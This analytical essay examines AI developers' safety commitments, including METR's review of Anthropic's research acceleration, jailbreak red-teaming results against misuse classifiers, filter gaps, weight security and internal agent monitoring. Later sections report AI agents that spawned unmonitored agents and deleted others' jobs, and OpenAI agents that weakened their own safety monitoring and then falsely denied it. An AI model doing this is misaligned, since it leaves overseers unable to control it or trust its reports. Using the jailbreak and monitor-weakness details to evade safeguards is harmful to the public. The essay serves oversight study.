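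METR's main public measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In Anthropic's example of a 9-fold yearly scaleup, 1.9 times the old rate would mean a 65-fold scaleup in a year. The interval would run from 27-fold to about 470-fold, so small differences in the estimated rate correspond to large differences in progress.

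METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had reported when it released a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is because METR included newer, unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone with only the public models could have argued that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

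Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval, which makes sense because the interval cannot account for doubts about the index itself.

METR also had to work out what caused the speed-up, and was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. The timing fits this estimate, since the bend in the scores came at around the time Claude became able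 to write code by itself for hours. Anthropic's own figures also show that the share of research work Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none to about a quarter by August.

Employees gave much larger numbers in informal polls on the company's Slack. Users of its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed.

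### Objections to the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate was lower. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, he calculated that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, that would be a 22-fold scaleup in a year, rather than 81-fold.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. This may well be correct, and METR did say that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But outside critics like Ord can attack only the evidence that METR was allowed to publish, and METR can't publish the rest to defend its conclusion.

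Outsiders can check some of the argument with public data. METR varied the statistical methods and the set of benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still gave a roughly twofold speed-up. Rodriguez also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. However, Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than when they are compared with its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less tuned to the tests.

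Public data also suggest that a better training method could be the cause. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. Reasoning models had existed for about a year by October 2025, so they do not easily explain a new bend in the trend at that point. But they show that a better training method can double the rate at which benchmark scores rise without any automation of research.

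*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's report, lists other reasons why METR's estimate might be wrong. The index focuses on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast. But some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index had sometimes underestimated the growth in real-world impact.

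### Testing each part of the threshold

METR's evidence supports some parts of the threshold much better than others:

| Part of the threshold | Evidence | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling observed | 1.9 times, interval 1.5 to 2.8 | Close, and the data cannot settle it |
| Doubling expected | Anthropic's forecasts, which it redacted | Yes according to Anthropic, but readers cannot check |
| Double the fastest earlier rate | METR's baseline period may have been slow | Uncertain |
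| Double the rate expected without AI | AI caused about 80% of the speed-up | Depends on how one reads the clause |
| Plausible link to automation | The same 80% estimate, and the timing | Yes |
| Even greater acceleration likely | METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months | Plausible, with low confidence |

If we treat METR's interval as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that progress had at least doubled is about 40%. A company that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would conclude that it had not observed a doubling, while one that acts unless the chance is below 5% would treat the threshold as crossed. Both would be following Anthropic's policy, because it does not specify how sure the company has to be.

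The clause about the rate expected without AI is the most awkward. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, other improvements caused the remaining 0.2, and the pace without AI would now be about 1.2. Double that is 2.4, so a pace of 2 would fall short. But Anthropic might instead have expected progress without AI to slow as easy discoveries ran out. The baseline would then be 1 or less, and a pace of 2 would be enough. METR had itself thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, partly because of such diminishing returns.

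This may be partly why people who accept similar numbers disagree. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold had apparently already been crossed. Rodriguez asked whether Anthropic hadn't already reached it, if METR was right. More precise measurement would not resolve the disagreement unless Anthropic also said how it calculates the baseline.

The same problem affected the August risk report. Anthropic had written that its leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the factor was so close to the threshold. METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

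METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The review therefore showed that the public had received a misleading idea of how close the call was, but not that Anthropic had reached the wrong answer. Anthropic could have prevented that misunderstanding by publishing the estimate and its margin of error.

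In the end Anthropic relied on its expectations, which are the hardest part for an outsider to check. There is good reason to include them because, as Zinner points out, by the time benchmark scores establish a faster trend, the research behind it has already happened. A trigger based on forecasts can go off earlier, as an alarm set below a capability threshold does. A company could make its forecasts easier to check by giving them to a reviewer before the models exist. The reviewer could keep them unpublished until the models are built, then compare them with how the models turned out.

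### Who could redact what

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used these rights to add a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

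Readers can be fairly sure of what METR concluded and that Anthropic did not write the conclusions. They have to trust METR on most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, its analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. This uncertainty makes a second opinion especially useful, but other experts cannot give one without seeing the evidence. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

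In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company redacted details of what was driving the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive, and because publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He still thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was continuing to assess the pros and cons.

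Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report at all. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wanted legislators to see the full report.

McCandlish's argument is strong for technical details, such as which change to training produced which gain. It is much weaker for a summary figure like 1.97, from which a competitor could learn very little about how to copy the result. It is also an argument against publication, so it gives no reason to withhold the same evidence from a second group of reviewers bound by the same duty of confidentiality. The company has a commercial reason to hide more than safety requires, and METR can currently report that this may have happened but cannot overrule the company.

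### METR's earlier reviews

Redactions had mattered much less in METR's earlier work. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato wrote online that none of the redactions had affected its conclusions. METR later reviewed Anthropic's models and conducted a joint study with four companies.

| Review | What METR could examine | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, plus additional evidence | Justified on balance |
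| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The unredacted report and other materials | METR summarised them in its review |
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | None important to the conclusions, except where noted |
| Automated research at Anthropic, May 2026 | Some of the non-public evidence | METR did not assess what Anthropic had left out |
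| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Most of the internal data it requested | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Sabotage risk is the chance that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its first report on this risk, Anthropic argued that it was very low but not negligible for Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR (2025) followed up on the arguments and received more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. An outside reviewer can therefore improve a company's argument before publication, but readers then cannot easily tell how weak the first draft was.

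METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the next sabotage report generally clearly represented, though more analysis would have helped in some places. Two months later, METR was much harsher about the company's case on automated research, which relied partly on the survey of 16 employees, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. A company can also keep evidence from readers by summarising it, without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says there were no specific redactions to comment on because Anthropic had summarised internal evidence instead of including it.

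METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the broader four-company pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies might deliberately cause harm. METR tested internal models and could read their chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. It organised the findings around what harmful actions agents could take, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. Each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

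The difference in subject probably explains why the pilot needed so few important redactions. Unlike evidence about what speeds up research, evidence that an agent misbehaves does not help competitors build a better model, though it may embarrass the company. If this explanation is right, companies will tend to redact most heavily when the threshold concerns automated research, and more practice at outside review will not change that.

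### What makes a review credible

Reviewers need enough access to notice what the company has overlooked or would prefer not to discuss. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it might have published a different answer if the investigation had lasted five weeks instead of eleven. A company could also mislead reviewers by showing them accurate data and withholding the part that mattered. METR reported that Anthropic had withheld some information, so readers at least know this is possible.

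Reviewers also need to be independent. When Anthropic's policy makes outside review mandatory, the reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in the company. Nobody who works on the review may be a relative, partner or housemate of an employee, and the trust that helps oversee Anthropic must approve the reviewer. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. According to METR's *Updates*, in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not depend on any one developer for income.

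METR depends on developers for access. AI companies also let it use their models for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A reviewer that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. It is somewhat reassuring that METR criticised Anthropic's argument in May and the company still gave it access three months later. But Anthropic might have been less welcoming after a finding that stopped a product launch, and nobody has tested that yet.

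The right to publish matters as much as access. The terms for mandatory review in Anthropic's policy look better for readers than the ones METR worked under. A reviewer gets the risk report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights. The reviewer must not disclose confidential information, such as a model's size or architecture, but can otherwise publish freely, including criticism of the company's conduct. It must also say whether the missing material affected any of its disagreements.

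These terms may not apply yet, because they become mandatory only once Anthropic concludes that a model in the report "crosses the threshold". In November the company based its decision on future models and its overall pace, and said that Mythos 5.2 did not qualify, so it could argue that it has met the threshold but does not yet have a model that requires outside review. That argument would be weak, because elsewhere the policy includes reviewed risk reports in its plans for a company that has met the threshold. Anthropic could settle this by saying it considers review mandatory from now on.

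Even a credible review can arrive too late. METR published its correction to the August risk report 83 days after the report came out and 113 days after the end of the period it covered. Two more internal models had finished training in the meantime. Anthropic's policy asks mandatory reviewers to comment within 30 days, which would help, but a reviewer who has to request each dataset and learn how the company works will struggle to do much in that time.

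### Evaluators who work inside the company

Amodei proposes independent evaluators with access similar to employees', so that an evaluator already inside the company would not have to start from scratch each time. McCandlish described such evaluators as part of Anthropic's commitment to "pacing the frontier", and said METR's assessment was separate from that plan but illustrated why it was a good idea.

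There are small precedents for embedding an outside evaluator in an AI company. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing similar work on OpenAI's monitoring. These visits were short and had a specific task, whereas an embedded evaluator would stay longer and could decide what to investigate.

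An embedded evaluator could make a large difference for the research threshold. The evaluator could see each new model's scores as they arrived, read the company's forecasts when staff wrote them, and ask engineers whether a reported speed-up matched their experience. If the company changed the wording of a threshold shortly before a deadline, the evaluator could find out why. An outside team that visits for eleven weeks has to reconstruct most of this from documents and interviews.

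The evaluator would still face the ambiguity in METR's numbers, because closer access to the data does not make a benchmark more realistic or fix an unclear baseline. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's assumptions and loyalties. Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce this risk, though each new one would need time to learn the company's systems. A company could also end the arrangement unless the law required it to admit inspectors.

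A company that hosts embedded evaluators should therefore agree with them in advance on what they may always publish. For Anthropic's threshold, this could be the evaluators' monthly estimate of the probability that the company has crossed it, with a note on whether the estimate depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see. A single probability would give competitors almost nothing to copy. If Anthropic had published such an estimate in August, readers would have known that the company's experts and METR's leaned towards "not crossed" but thought it was close.

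## Evidence that the promised safeguards exist and work

A developer can honestly report that its model has crossed a threshold and still fail to protect the model properly, so the "then" part of a commitment needs its own evidence. A developer that says it has a misuse filter in place is claiming that the filter exists, that it always runs on everything it should cover, and that it is strong enough to stop the people the developer is worried about.

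Anyone with an account can easily check that a filter exists by sending a forbidden question and seeing whether it is blocked. To show that the filter runs all the time, a developer needs records covering every route to the model, because a filter that works on the public website may be off for some business customers. To show that the filter is strong enough, somebody has to attack it with the skill, time and money that a real attacker would have.

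### How a misuse filter works

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around this training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model ignore its restrictions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added a second layer of defence called constitutional classifiers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

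To train the classifiers, Anthropic described three kinds of use: prohibited, permissible but related to the threat, and clearly permissible. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind. The middle category is important because a filter that blocked all of biology would stop every dangerous answer but also prevent biologists from using the model. Slower, more accurate classifiers check conversations afterwards for jailbreaks that the fast ones missed. Customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption.

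Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. Its classifiers are therefore mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, rather than to block every harmful fact.

### Why Anthropic acted before it was sure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the stronger safeguards after the mixed biology results for Opus 4, but Anthropic had already decided to use them. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was still far enough below the threshold not to need them, but it had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to protect its next top model even if it had not yet found that the safeguards were necessary. It wanted them ready before it needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults that it could fix only through use. It could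 also remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Acting early avoids much of the difficulty of an uncertain trigger, but a company will do it only when the response imposes a fairly small burden. The classifiers needed moderate extra computing and affected little legitimate traffic. Anthropic later wrote that it had implemented this whole set of safeguards at a reasonable cost, but that it might not be able to do so at higher levels.

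### What the attackers managed

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out the evidence that the filters were strong enough. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the filters. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. In an earlier study with 405 invited participants, nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attempts.

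The filters were hard to beat, but four successes out of 339 is still about 1.2%. At that rate, if 100 equally skilled people tried independently, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one would succeed, and that person could share the method. However, the participants had help that a real attacker would lack, since Anthropic graded their answers and let them try again.

The classifiers in the challenge were also not the ones that Anthropic released. The released versions were smaller and had to block fewer legitimate requests, so Anthropic acknowledged that they might be easier to beat. It therefore ran automated tests on the new classifiers:

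| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreak techniques | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks collected from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% |
| Virology troubleshooting test | 72.3% |
| A general test of hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

The last two figures are less worrying than they look, because those tests omit the most dangerous questions. The 98.3% is harder to interpret. The older classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, blocked only 93.1% of the same material. A filter can therefore miss individual attacks fairly often and still stop anyone from getting a whole series of answers. It could also block 99% of known attacks and fail every time against one new method.

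Anthropic also offers outsiders a bug bounty of up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of the current classifiers. At 50 hours of work, the maximum comes to $520 an hour. By May 2025, the bounty and other red-teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had a fix for each. An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence, because someone who finds a jailbreak may be able to sell it for more elsewhere.

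### How much a jailbroken model still helps

Even a successful jailbreak may produce worse answers than an unprotected model would give. Across the eight questions in the public challenge, answers from successful jailbreaks earned about 69% as many points as answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic called the unprotected model's scores "consistently much higher", although the jailbroken answers scored better on one question. The comparison probably exaggerates how much a jailbreak lowers the quality of answers, because participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score.

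Anthropic tested this more directly in a small trial that asked 24 people with no biology experience to write a plan for obtaining a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight also had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a jailbreak developed by an expert. The jailbreak group did not do detectably better than the internet-only group, even though it had an extra day. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both.

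The trial is good evidence that this jailbreak was not very useful. But with eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks are equally weak.

### How long a jailbreak stays open

Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, so its argument depends on fixing them quickly. In one experiment, it had a language model write many variations on attacks from the first half of a set of about 16,000 prompts, then trained a classifier on those variations. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though releasing it could take days. The new classifier also raised the false alarm rate on one set of harmless science questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

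Anthropic expected that effective and publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. The danger depends heavily on how those days are spread out. A person who needs months of advice will keep losing access if each jailbreak lasts two days, but might be able to finish if the same number of days comes as one two-month stretch. Anthropic would therefore give readers a better idea of the risk by publishing the longest stretch as well as the overall share of days.

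The assumption that attackers need months of help is also questionable. In Anthropic's trial with 24 people, those with an unprotected model wrote significantly better plans within two days. They might still have failed in the laboratory without further advice, but someone could get a plan during a short gap in the safeguards and follow it later. Anthropic recognised this possibility, thought it less likely, and left it out of its main analysis.

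Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm, and admitted that others might reasonably read it as demanding more. The chief executive and another company officer then decided whether the safeguards met the standard. Outsiders could not fully check the decision because the public report left out the details of the threat model.

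Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a more testable standard for the filters, which must be "at least as robust" as the original constitutional classifiers. A reviewer could check this by keeping a copy of the 2025 classifiers and trying new attacks on both. But the new filters might pass and still be too weak, because attackers have also improved since 2025.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August report that the UK AI Security Institute finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other sources do. Readers should therefore be less reassured when a company's own red team finds no jailbreaks than when the institute finds none.

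### Eleven months with the filters off

These tests all measure how strong the filters are when they run. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

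Public red-teaming could not have uncovered this, because the filters on the public product worked as promised. Anthropic's records would not have shown it either, because the setting kept the traffic out of the review system. An auditor might have caught it by comparing the number of answers the models produced with the number the classifiers checked. This comparison requires no access to the conversations, so it would be a good routine check for any developer that promises to filter all its traffic.

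Anthropic had planned to keep an inventory of its models across all its products, to make sure the filters covered them. But its February 2026 risk report did not treat the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent through the platforms. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring if Claude rarely missed a dangerous conversation. Staff could test that by reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

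Anthropic learned of a smaller failure only through an outside tip. Some contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, ran without its biological filters for about two weeks of the period when they had access. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But a company can respond quickly only to gaps it knows about, and Anthropic said this failure made it more likely that other gaps remained.

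Different versions of one model can also have different filters. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, as rud.is explains. Testing Fable 5's filters therefore reveals very little about how well Anthropic protects Mythos 5.

### Keeping the weights from being stolen

Filters offer no protection if somebody steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Many companies describe their protection against theft using the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 ordinary professional hackers, and SL3 criminal groups. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and SL5 their top-priority operations.

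In May 2025 Anthropic promised protection against most attackers who do not work for a state, a level of security close to SL3. It said it had added more than 100 security controls. For instance, anyone who wants access to the weights needs a physical key, a stated reason and approval from a second person. The company also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice.

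The promise did not cover state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, or "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined these insiders as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The promise therefore covered most employees, but not those best placed to steal a model.

### Why security is hard to prove in public

A company can publish its filter test results fairly safely, but a full account of its security would help attackers. They would learn which systems have exceptions, how much data can leave before an alarm goes off, and which known faults are still unfixed. Companies therefore publish general descriptions, which can show that they have a security programme but not that it works.

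The absence of a known theft does not prove much either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals the weights in a given year. If the company would notice 90% of thefts, a year with no sign of one lowers the chance that one took place to about 1%. If the thieves are so skilled that the company would notice only 10% of thefts, the chance is still about 9%.

A confidential audit could provide better evidence without revealing the details. Anthropic's 2025 policy describes how independent experts can review the company's account of the threats it faces, auditors can take samples to check whether the controls consistently work as intended, and skilled hackers can try to break in to test whether the controls are strong enough. However, the policy required Anthropic only to develop plans for these audits, so the company could activate the safeguards before any auditor had approved them.

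Anthropic reported that outside auditors had examined the initial design and suggested important improvements. It also had several standard security certificates, some of which required audits. These are useful evidence of ordinary good practice, but the certificates do not show whether a company could stop a foreign intelligence service.

Confidential review already works for other kinds of evidence. For example, METR (2026) used nonpublic evidence from Anthropic to review the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6. After a security audit, a company could publish who carried it out and when, which class of attacker the audit simulated, whether the attack succeeded, and how many serious faults remained. Attackers would learn little from this, especially if the company fixed the worst faults before publishing.

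### Security that one company cannot provide

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it noted that RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. The most capable states can recruit employees, tamper with equipment before it arrives and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. A company cannot investigate its staff and suppliers the way a government can. Even below SL5, the security work could be too much for a small developer. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), METR's policy director, Chris Painter, described how a company of 30 people might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security.

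Anthropic has changed its promises accordingly. The 2025 policy required at least protection against theft by states once a model could dramatically accelerate AI research. In the July 2026 version, roughly SL4 security at that point is only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, which it reported launching by April 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic describes such goals as "no hard commitments".

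Outsiders can check more easily whether Anthropic has finished a project than whether it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. But Anthropic could finish every project and still have its model weights stolen by such a service. RAND's judgement about SL5 is also a weak reason to drop a requirement for SL4, a lower standard. A better reason is Karnofsky's view that Anthropic could not reach the necessary security in time without pausing, and that its competitors would not pause too.

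The gap matters in practice now that Anthropic says it has met its threshold for accelerated research. In August, Mowshowitz noted that the company still had only its 2025 level of protection against theft and treated state attackers as out of scope. He thought this was inadequate for an unreleased model that may have been the best in the world.

### Watching the company's own agents

Companies also promise to monitor the AI agents they use internally. Other AI models usually do most of this monitoring by reading records of what the agents did and passing suspicious cases to people. According to Mowshowitz, people at Anthropic review about 50 of these cases a week.

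In August 2026 this monitoring still did not cover all employees or all work on Anthropic's most sensitive computing systems. In one incident, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents that were also unmonitored. Staff noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. An agent that caused no obvious damage might have run unnoticed for much longer.

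The monitoring also has weaknesses where it does run. A METR staff member tested it and found several new vulnerabilities. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, but Mowshowitz found this not very comforting, since it means the known ones were worse. In two of Anthropic's own tests, a step meant to discard false alarms also discarded most of the real problems.

Companies can easily overstate how thoroughly they have tested a monitoring system. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to explain that red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring, not the full system. A chain of monitors can fail at any point, so a strong result for one part does not show that a person would learn of an agent's misbehaviour.

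In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, a company can't rely on monitoring that the monitored agents can change.

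A company can check that its monitoring still works by planting harmless test incidents and seeing whether the alarm reaches the right people. If it plants 20 incidents at random times and catches them all, it can be 95% confident that the monitoring misses fewer than 14% of incidents of that kind. An outside evaluator could choose the times so that staff could not prepare. The test is weaker evidence that monitoring would catch an agent that is trying to hide, since the agent may behave quite differently from the planted incidents.

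### Delay

When safeguards are not ready, the remaining response is to wait. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if measurements during training showed that a new model was as capable as one that required the stronger security, and that security was not yet in place, Anthropic would pause the training until it was.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had postponed the training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. So although the announcement came 20 days after Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated research, outsiders should be cautious about counting the delay as a response to meeting that threshold.

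A delay with a date is easier to check than most safeguards. If Anthropic started the training in December, many employees would know that it had broken its commitment. Outsiders still can't check whether the delay is really six weeks, because they have to trust the company about when the training would otherwise have begun.

They can't see the effect of the delay at all. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, only about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. One likely reason is that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so its staff can keep finding improvements to use when the training starts.

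The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks well. Closing a serious security gap before the model exists might matter far more than having dangerous capabilities arrive two days later. To judge this, a reviewer would need a list of what Anthropic intended to fix and would need to check in January how much of it was done. A stronger commitment would end the delay when the safeguards pass a named test, whatever the date.

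Painter explained that the original proposals for these policies let a developer continue rather than stop alone if it thought the danger from other companies' models was already intolerable. The developer would then have to warn the authorities, call for government action and tell the public why it was continuing. These duties matter because a company in a race can nearly always argue that stopping would only help someone worse, and a public warning at least gives other people the chance to disagree.

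### OpenAI's response to its "Critical" rating

OpenAI's decision that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity was a demanding test of a written commitment. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. The version published in April 2025 also called for the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

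The pause OpenAI announced in August 2026 covered only work that did not meet tighter security requirements. This partial pause may still have complied with the framework if OpenAI had already specified the necessary controls, but an outsider cannot tell whether it had or whether the controls were good enough. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and later released the model.

| What OpenAI says | What an outsider can confirm |
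|---|---|
| Astra reached the Critical level | The UK AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated network strongly support this |
| It paused work that did not meet tighter security requirements | The date of the announcement, but not which work stopped or for how long |
| It monitors its most capable training runs | Very little, although staff from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing its monitoring |
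| The released models have cyber safeguards | That the safeguards exist, and how they respond to test requests on the public product |

Outsiders therefore have much stronger evidence for the trigger than for the response. The disclosure that agents had weakened OpenAI's monitoring came seven weeks after the company confirmed the rating, which is a good reason not to rely on the company's statements alone. OpenAI could let a reviewer compare its computing records with the dates of the pause, and publish only whether the restricted work had stopped. This would reveal almost nothing about how to build or attack the model.

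## The public record: policy changes, ratings, incidents and insiders

People without access to a company can still check some of its commitments. They can read them, compare each version with the last, and watch for news that a model has done something the company said it would prevent.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, four in the first 20 months and five in the 19 weeks from February 24, 2026. It keeps old versions online and, for several, offers a marked-up copy that shows every change. It lists none for version 3.0, the February rewrite, which changed the most.

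In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for AI safety level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. The order matters because a company that writes a test after seeing the model can choose one that gives the result it wants. The promise was gone by version 3.0, in which Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model would then need. That is believable, given how quickly the company's biology tests stopped being informative. But Anthropic could have kept a weaker promise, such as publishing each test a few months before using it.

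The bigger change in version 3.0 was to the promise to pause when safeguards were not ready. Anthropic now describes its plans for better safeguards as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It promises to grade its own progress openly and keep its old plans online. It also says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it cannot reach it. Outsiders can check most of this, but a company can miss a goal without breaking its word, as long as it admits the miss.

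Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky had made a different argument, that hard thresholds put pressure on a company to misjudge its own models.

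Critics see this as a broken promise. They argue that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that anyone could have predicted in 2023 that competitors might not pause. Defenders reply that the policy always allowed revisions, and that Anthropic had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The defenders are right that Anthropic changed the rule before breaking it, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw when keeping it would hurt the company. The change soon had practical effects. When Anthropic said in November that it had met its research threshold, its policy no longer required protection against theft by states.

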